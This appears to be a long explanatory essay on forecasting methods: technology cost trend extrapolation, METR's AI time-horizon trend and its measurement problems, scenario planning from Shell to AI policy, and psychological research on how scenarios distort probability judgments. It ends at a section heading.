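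The table includes the last column because the simple formula underestimates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates. They fitted trends to the previous five years of changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The model fitted well once they assumed that 63% of each year's shock recurs the year after. They chose that figure to match the errors, so the fit is not an independent test, though it is encouraging that one figure worked across twenty horizons.

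The formula also treats *K* as known. If a forecaster estimates *K* from the same *m* changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 9/7 with ten years of data.

Using 33 years of solar prices and a model with persistent shocks, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With independent shocks, the estimate would have been about 1%.

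They forecast the median price rather than the mean, and the difference matters over long periods. A price can end up more dollars above the median than below it, so the mean is higher than the median. With ten years of data, *K* = 0.15 and independent shocks, the mean is about 25% above the median after ten years and nearly double it after twenty. If the log price drifts down by 0.10 a year, the mean starts to rise after about 39 years, although the median keeps falling. By then the mean mostly reflects the small chance that the forecaster got the drift badly wrong.

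These tests were too easy in one respect. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full record showed no significant improvement. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have done that. The measured errors apply to technologies that a forecaster already has good reason to think are improving.

### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) generated cost forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and compared them with actual costs in 2019. One set of forecasts came from experts, whom researchers had asked for probabilities. The others came from four models that predicted costs from either time, as in Moore's law, or cumulative installed capacity, as in Wright's law.

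The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread policies and social and market forces had changed the energy sector's structure. Six technologies subject to the same forces provide less evidence than six independent cases would, so the result supports distrusting experts' narrow ranges more than it supports a general ranking of methods.

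In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, by contrast, costs tended to fall slightly less than the trend implied beyond about eleven years. Neither study gives a forecaster good reason to always adjust a trend in the same direction.

When Meng and colleagues forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models' cost forecasts were lower for more modular technologies and higher for less modular ones. This suggests that modularity might be a better basis for a reference class than a technology's industry.

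### One AI trend, three forecasts

The most influential trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project has used this trend in its forecasts, including *AI 2027*.

METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve:

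chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length for a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date on a log scale and fits a line.

In January 2026, METR published revised estimates from 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had an estimated 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. The last column of the table below extends each trend by a year from Opus 4.5.

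| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five after only one year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, longer windows gave smaller errors, which would favor the 19-hour forecast. But longer windows help only if the underlying rate is stable, and people disagreed about whether it had changed in 2024. AI horizons were also growing faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample had improved, including DNA sequencing.

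The starting point was uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would widen the 93-hour forecast to a range of about 49 to 211 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, was measured at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The three trends give about 7, 9 and 11 hours for three months after Opus 4.5, all within that interval, so the new result couldn't distinguish between them.

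Some of this noise comes from how the curve is fitted. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. In the same analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizon. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the original 12-hour estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems.

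An error in slope matters more to a long forecast than an error in level. If 7 hours is right and the doubling time is still 89 days, each milestone arrives about 65 days later than it would from 12 hours. An error in the doubling time shifts later milestones by more than earlier ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Choosing a different window more than halves the doubling time, so it is a bigger problem than uncertainty in the completion times. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope.

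Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR put the time horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at under 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) at an hour. Some of the rapid growth in the shorter windows may therefore have come from models crossing this easier range. If so, extrapolating that growth would overestimate future time horizons.

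### What the tasks leave out

As of March 2026, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and as of January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, METR added a notice to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three one-year forecasts were above that limit, so the suite in use when METR made the table could not have shown which was right.

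The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether each one was completed successfully. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in science questions and mathematics contests as well as software, but answers to those questions and contests are also easy to check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived and the human sample so small and biased that the results are almost no evidence about the automation of real work.

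Some evidence from real work is now available for comparison. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete with a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months.

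The agents' level of performance was much lower than the benchmark would suggest, though. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete well over half of tasks lasting four to eight hours, but OpenAI's agents completed about a third. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. A forecaster who wants to predict real research work should probably discount METR's horizons heavily and expect different growth rates at different levels of reliability.

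In November 2026, METR broadened its tests with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

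### When the trend changes

A trend fitted to past data can't show that the process behind it is about to change. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve did. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown. But as METR notes, the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

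The speed-up in 2024 shows how long a change can stay in doubt. METR's original report raised the possibility, but the evidence was only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI later found a clear acceleration on several measures. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

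The same post gives an example of an inside-view correction. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expected the slowdown because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and could not keep doing so once that share was large.

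Extending the older trend gave poor forecasts in the meantime. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee recalled that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for the year, the employee already thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

By the autumn METR had found another possible change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic, where progress on an index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. It also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate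 the acceleration.

Even the shape of this change depended on which models people counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models made the change look like a lasting increase in the rate. A single jump raises the whole forecast line without changing its slope, while a lasting increase makes the line steeper, so its gap from the old forecast widens every year.

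People also respond to the trend itself. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the best time-horizon scores, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. People could also respond by slowing progress. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, and Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, notes that companies or governments could lengthen timelines by agreeing to limit progress. If growth had stopped for six months of the year after Opus 4.5, the 89-day trend would have given a time horizon of 22 hours at the end of that year instead of 93, close to the 19 hours that the slowest trend gives without a pause.

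## How are scenarios built, and should they carry probabilities?

Many companies took up scenario planning because trend forecasts fail when the process behind the trend changes. Pierre Wack, who helped develop the method at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, made the best-known case for it. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so managers come to trust their forecasts in calm years and get no warning of the shifts that make a whole strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

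Wack concluded that managers should stop looking for a better forecast and plan for several futures. His examples don't quite support this, because a forecaster who has missed a turning point can also respond by giving wider ranges. A better reason was his view that managers would ignore even an accurate warning if it didn't fit their picture of how the business worked.

### Four stories from two uncertainties

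The most familiar way to build scenarios starts from a decision, which determines what the planners need to know. Suppose a pensions ministry must decide this year how to fund pensions until 2060, while drug companies are testing pills meant to slow aging. The planners list the factors that could affect the result, such as the pills' effects and price, birth rates, and how long people want to work.

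Next they separate what is predetermined from what is uncertain. By "predetermined" Wack meant events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood within days. The ministry knows that everyone who will turn 65 by 2060 is already an adult, so it can estimate the number of future pensioners fairly well, except for the effects of migration and the pills.

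The planners then pick the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision and make them the axes of a grid. Here the two might be what the pills do and who can get them.

| | Most people can get the pills | Only the rich can get them |
|---|---|---|
| The pills add healthy years | Long careers | Two lifespans |
| The pills add mostly frail years | Long illness | Private clinics |

The planners write a story for each cell and work out what it would mean for the decision. Raising the pension age would succeed in "Long careers" and fail in "Long illness", where people in their seventies are alive but can't work. In the other two stories, the pension bill hardly changes. Finally, they choose warning signs that would show early which story is coming true. They could watch whether clinical trials find less disability as well as fewer deaths, and whether insurers agree to pay for the pills.

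Wack had tried a grid like this around 1970 at Shell's French company, crossing the supply of natural gas (large or small) with French oil policy (liberalized or unchanged). He wrote that combining obvious uncertainties gave "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions." Shell's top managers likewise could not base any decision on the first company-wide scenarios in 1971. Wack came to regard such scenarios as a way for planners to learn about a system before they wrote anything for managers.

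Wack's team learned mostly by studying the people involved. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so its government had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices instead of higher output. The team concluded that exporters would not keep raising production to meet demand, whatever else happened.

In September 1972, Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. One had an oil supply disruption in 1975. The other assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and the planners included it largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that outcome. In the "three miracles" scenario, every oil region had to yield very large discoveries, exporters had to pump as much as consumers wanted, and nothing could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region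 a 30% chance of the necessary discoveries. If the regions were independent, the chance that just three of them would all yield those discoveries would be under 3%.

By 1973, according to Wack, the team considered a disruption certain and had dropped the scenarios without one. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, only to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. This is close to a mainline forecast, because the planners expected one main event and varied its timing and how governments responded to it.

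### Was Shell ready for the 1973 oil shock?

In October 1973 Arab oil exporters imposed an embargo, and that winter the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to $12, according to GEO ExPro. Shell (2024) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it."

Wack's papers and British government records support part of this story. Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) uses them to show that Shell's planners warned governments of a crisis before it happened. In May 1973 the planners also wrote a report around a single scenario of a threat to the industrialized world.

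They were much less accurate about the price. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, about half of what oil soon cost. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, says he had earlier given its chairman a single best guess of $10 to $12. If his memory is right, his forecast was closer to the actual price than any of the scenarios.

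Shell's preparation is harder to establish than its foresight. Wack admitted that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on them. He also dated "the Rapids", the most famous of the scenarios, to 1973. Jefferson says the term first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, dates the start of work on the Rapids to 1971.

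The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's strategy at all, and thinks Wack and his associates built up his reputation afterward. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show an influence on the company. Jefferson gives an unflattering example of that influence, in which the early scenarios encouraged Shell to invest in nuclear power. Shell bought half of a reactor business in 1973 and sold its share in 1981 after deciding that the reactor couldn't be built profitably.

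Other oil companies besides Shell also warned governments of shortages, and *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a BP study that foresaw OPEC, the exporters' organization, restricting supply. Knowledge of the oil business may therefore explain Shell's warning better than the scenario method does. Shell is the method's most celebrated success, but it is a single case without a comparison group. Most companies that write scenarios struggle to make decisions from them, according to strategy+business.

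### Combining many parameters

A grid has room for only two uncertainties. If planners add more, there are soon too many combinations to write up. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives an example of 14 parameters about advanced AI, with 47 possible values between them and 15,116,544 combinations. Planners who want many parameters often use morphological analysis, in which they list the possible values of each parameter, form every combination and discard the inconsistent ones.

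The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its 2025 AI scenarios this way. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major policy decisions. They cut these to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as public backlash and job losses. They then turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One question was whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, would sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers.

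The staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. They gave four examples, which would leave 210 of the 512 sets if applied as strict rules. But the reasons for the four were very different:

- One developer can't be a year ahead of every competitor while the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. This is close to a logical contradiction, although a Chinese developer with a long lead would satisfy both conditions as worded.
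- The US and China won't start an all-out AI race unless AI can automate AI research. This is a prediction about governments, and it could be wrong.
- The staff left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said this was not unlikely, only less relevant to policy.
- They also dropped futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals, because alignment would matter less there.

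They used judgment to group the remaining sets into ten storylines, then revised the storylines with help from 20 outside experts. The published report, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving its five scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. But its staff had already made judgments about probability when they discarded combinations as implausible. Readers can't tell whether a future was left out because it was impossible, seemed unlikely or seemed uninteresting.

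### The climate dispute

Climate researchers argued about the same omission of probabilities in 2001. The year before, the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and declined to call any of them most likely. The report recommends scenarios for complex systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or scientifically very uncertain.

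The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments can't decide how much to spend on preventing dangerous warming without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if emissions experts don't estimate the probabilities, users will make up their own. Two climate modelers did so within weeks. In July 2001, to produce a probability range for future warming, they treated 35 of the panel's scenarios as equally likely because the panel hadn't assigned them probabilities.

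Equal weighting makes an outcome's probability depend on how the future was divided into scenarios, so it is less neutral than it looks. If one of four scenarios has high emissions, equal weighting gives high emissions a 25% chance. Splitting that scenario into two variants raises the chance to 40% without any new evidence about emissions.

That July, two leaders of the scenario project, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur." They thought probability belonged to natural science, where researchers can repeat an experiment and count the results. They feared that experts' guesses about society would hide the uncertainty. Others added that people change their behavior in response to forecasts, so assigning a probability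 to future emissions could alter them.

The argument about repetition would also rule out probabilities for elections. Nobody can rerun an election, but forecasters give probabilities for elections and can check their calibration over many of them. The point about behavior is more serious, but experts can address much of it with conditional probabilities. The panel's scenarios already assumed no new climate policies, so experts could have estimated how likely various levels of emissions were under that assumption.

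In practice, a scenario is also often the wrong thing to assign a probability to. The UK Government Office for Science built five scenarios from six uncertainties for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. Probabilities for overlapping scenarios need not add up to 1, and a scenario specific enough to exclude the others has a probability close to zero. Experts can avoid both problems by assigning probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as emissions between two levels in 2100, and using scenarios only to illustrate them.

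After reviewing how energy analysts used scenarios, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines mislead readers, because each added detail makes a future less probable but easier to picture. A reader with a few vivid stories in mind may neglect the many other ways of reaching the same level of emissions, or a level outside the range those stories cover. They recommended that analysts begin with the range of possible outcomes and ask what could cause a result at or beyond its edges.

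Later events supported Schneider's worry about users. Around 2011, climate modelers adopted a new set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, was meant to explore a high-risk future, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as though the world were heading there. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature*, noting that the pathway generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. A stated probability might not have prevented the misuse, but it would have made the mistake easier to spot.

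But a number can mislead. VipulNaik (2014), in *Claim*, preferred scenarios for AI partly because experts who are asked for dates without having thought about the subject produce "a fake sense of precision." A commenter replied, "Why wouldn't you do both?" Doing both seems right, since readers can't recover a probability from a set of stories. Experts can give a rough one with a wide range, which readers can ignore if they distrust it.

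### Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

When experts can't agree even roughly on probabilities and the decision can't wait, analysts can use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed. With a computer model, they try each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They revise the policy to reduce those failures, then ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter. The aim is a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

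The pensions ministry can do this by hand with three futures. It merges the two stories in which only the rich get the pills, because both affect pensions in much the same way. The table gives an invented net benefit for each policy, in billions of dollars, and one expert's probabilities.

| Policy | Few people get the pills (60%) | Many get them and stay healthy (30%) | Many get them and become frail (10%) | Expected value |
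|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 100 | 30 | −60 | 63 |
| Raise the pension age to 75 | 20 | 120 | −20 | 46 |
| Build a reserve fund | 60 | 60 | 40 | 58 |

A ministry that maximizes expected value, the probability-weighted mean, keeps the present system. If it requires a benefit of at least 30 in every future, only the reserve fund qualifies. The fund also has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. Its maximum regret is 60, compared with 80 for raising the pension age and 100 for keeping the present system.

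The ministry can then work out which probabilities would make it prefer one policy over another. If the first future stays twice as likely as the second, the present system has the higher expected value as long as the chance of widespread frailty is below about 14%. The expert put that chance at 10%. Few people would trust an estimate about unproven pills enough to rely on so small a difference, so the ministry has a good case for the fund.

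But the case depends on frailty having a real chance. If its probability were 1%, the fund would give up about $15 billion in expected value to guard against something that almost certainly won't happen. The fund also might no longer pass if the analysts added a future in which inflation wipes it out. Robust decision making lets people act on rougher probabilities than an expected-value calculation requires, but they still have to judge which futures are likely enough to include.

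### Testing AI policies against a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, challenges anyone with a proposal for managing advanced AI to test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. Such a story is only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a bid for a construction contract, but being unable to write one is a bad sign for the proposal.

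The group found that writing scenarios helped with its own plans. In one story, the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. While writing it, the group realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash program to develop that technology earlier in the story, and gave such a program higher priority in its real recommendations.

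Their treatment of legal liability is less convincing. They argue that making AI companies liable for harm would be of little help in the world of *AI 2027*, once an American company must choose between continuing with an AI it may not be able to control and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. That may be so, but they are judging liability by a single scenario. If the main danger is that criminals misuse AI while the courts still work, liability could do a lot of good. The group grants this, and says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

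One reader argued in the comments that political leaders often act against their country's interests, so a story in which everyone follows incentives may be unrealistic. An author replied to the AI Futures Project's critics that a plan can rely on a leader behaving irrationally, provided its supporters explain why the leader would. Another commenter pointed out that whoever writes a scenario also decides who has authority and who obeys. A writer can have a government pause AI development in a single sentence, even if no official has the legal power to order a pause or the means to enforce one. The people proposing a policy are the least likely to notice such a gap, so the test would be harder to pass if their opponents wrote what happens next.

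## Does imagining futures improve probability judgments or distort them?

People who imagine an outcome, or read a story that leads up to it, tend to think it more likely afterward. This effect is the main objection to using scenarios to set probabilities. But the higher estimate may be more accurate if the person had overlooked something before. In the one large randomized trial, forecasters given 45 minutes of training in scenario thinking did slightly better than those with no training, but not as well as those trained in probability.

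### When a longer story seems more likely

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of each one. People who judge the pair more probable than one of the events commit the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman looked for this error among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

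| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The flood estimates come from a separate study of 245 students. All the figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.

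In every row, different people answered the two questions. This helps because someone who sees both versions side by side might take "a break in relations" to mean a break *without* an invasion, and could then rank an invasion and a break together as more likely without making a mistake. Forecasters who saw only one version had no reason to read it that way.

But the design can't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the first group's 0.14% was too low because hardly anyone in it had thought of Poland. The oil question gives this some support. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption makes people think of a price rise anyway. If so, the added cause works partly as a reminder, and a forecaster who had overlooked a route to an outcome would be right to raise the outcome's probability when reminded of it.

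Being reminded of a possibility can't explain the errors people make when they see both the general and the detailed version of an event. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. When the researchers made the person over 55 a different, unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the connection between age and heart attacks.

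Their explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than to judge how likely the two are together. Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 20% chance of causing a diplomatic break. The chance of both would be 0.2%. A forecaster who starts from the 20% and adjusts downward may still end up well above 0.2%.

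Motives, like causes, make an event seem more probable. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several possible conclusions. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, the description of the murder included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above addiction. Scenario writers are supposed to explain why each event happens. These explanations make a scenario useful for planning, but they also make it seem more probable.

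People can apply the conjunction rule when someone points it out. In one problem about rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones, students could bet on the sequence red, green, red, red, red, or on the same sequence with a green added at the end. Of 59 students, 63% preferred the longer sequence, although it could win only if the shorter one did too. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the arguments for each side of a similar bet, 76% picked the correct argument. Explaining the rule was much less effective in problems about people's personalities, which are closer to what most scenarios describe.

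Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or put bounds on a probability. They objected to making scenarios the main way to assign probabilities, partly because of the conjunction fallacy and partly because a story follows a single chain of events. A plan's success makes a good story because each step is likely, but the plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely, and no single story covers them all.

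Tetlock and colleagues describe the related and well-replicated error of underestimating how fast a risk adds up over time. A person who gives a war a 1% chance each year may in effect average the years and also give it about 1% for the whole century. Such a person needs to think of more ways the war could start, but risks judging each one by how convincing it sounds.

### Imagining an outcome and splitting it into parts

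In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll tested the effect of imagination by itself. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Everyone already knew that either man could win, so the effect probably didn't come from reminding people of a possibility they had neglected.

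Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991, including ones in which people had to explain an outcome instead of picturing it. He argued that people who picture or explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true, interpret the evidence to fit it, and then find it hard to treat the question as open again.

In 1994 Tversky and Koehler proposed support theory, which deals with the way a question divides up the possibilities. In this theory people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

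P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Splitting A into named parts, A₁ and A₂, leaves its total support the same or raises it:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

Suppose three laboratories are equally likely to be the first to make a drug that slows aging. A person asked about the first laboratory gives it 3 units of support and gives "one of the others" only 4, although they would give the other two 3 each if the question named them. They therefore judge the first laboratory's probability to be 3/7, or 43%. The same reasoning gives 43% for each of the other two. None of the three answers looks unreasonable by itself, but they add up to 129%.

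Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% won't always catch the problem. If the only question is whether the first laboratory will win, this person says 43% for yes and 57% for no, which add up to 100% even though the 43% is ten points too high.

Splitting a possibility can also make a forecast more accurate. If the question had named all three laboratories, each would have had 3 units of support out of 9, and the answer would have been the correct 33%. The distortion came from naming one possibility and grouping its rivals together. A scenario writer who describes one future in a hundred pages and dismisses all the others in a sentence creates the same distortion on a larger scale.

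### Tetlock's experts and the breakup of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on specialists in research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 experts, whom Cato Unbound describes as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Over many years, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from them on subjects such as elections, inflation and wars.

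As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or growing stronger at the next election. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The experts barely beat a rule that assigns each outcome a probability of one third, and they lost to simple formulas that assume the recent past will continue.

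Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their experience or field. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called them hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything, and foxes if they drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, and they changed their minds more when events proved them wrong.

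Being a fox was a disadvantage in the scenario exercises. Tetlock had experts consider possible futures for Canada, where Quebec's separatists wanted independence, and for the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, he took the simple question of whether the country would split and divided it into many specific paths. The paths combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness between the two sides, and the experts gave each path a probability.

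Their answers to the simple question had added up to about 100%. After the exercise, the average total was 158%. Tetlock, quoted in Econlib (2006), attributes this to vivid images and plausible plots, which make it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. Collins puts the foxes' total at 209%. Econlib reports that foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors, so the 209% may describe that group and not foxes in general.

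LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for experts than for educated people forecasting outside their field, larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and larger when scenarios were more detailed. Specialists know enough to fill in a convincing path to almost any outcome, and foxes are willing to take it seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed paths that didn't fit their theories, which kept their probability totals down but didn't make them better forecasters.

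Tetlock then asked the experts to adjust their figures so that they added up to 100%. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Suppose a fox first gave Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of holding together. After imagining a dozen ways it could break up and only a few ways it could hold together, the fox raises those figures to 70% and 90%. Dividing each by the total of 160% makes the chance of a breakup 44%, more than double the original forecast, even though the fox has no new evidence about Canada. The climate modelers who weighted every emissions scenario equally had a similar problem.

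According to Collins, the adjusted forecasts brought the foxes' accuracy down to the hedgehogs' level. This is weaker evidence than the totals. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and Econlib notes that the exercise raised probabilities for events that didn't happen. Any method that makes people expect more change will look inaccurate when the test cases don't change. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, and a slightly different vote might have made the same exercise look accurate.

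A better reason to expect harm on average is that, as LeCompte reports, Tetlock's forecasters gave too much probability to change even without scenarios, and experts did so more than nonspecialists. An exercise that makes change seem even more likely will usually make their forecasts worse, though it could help in a field where experts expect too little change.

The exercises were more useful for countering people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. LeCompte reports that working through scenarios set in actual past conditions partly corrected both foxes' and hedgehogs' memories of what they had predicted. But when the experts imagined alternative versions of history, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes again had the highest totals.

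### A randomized test of scenario training

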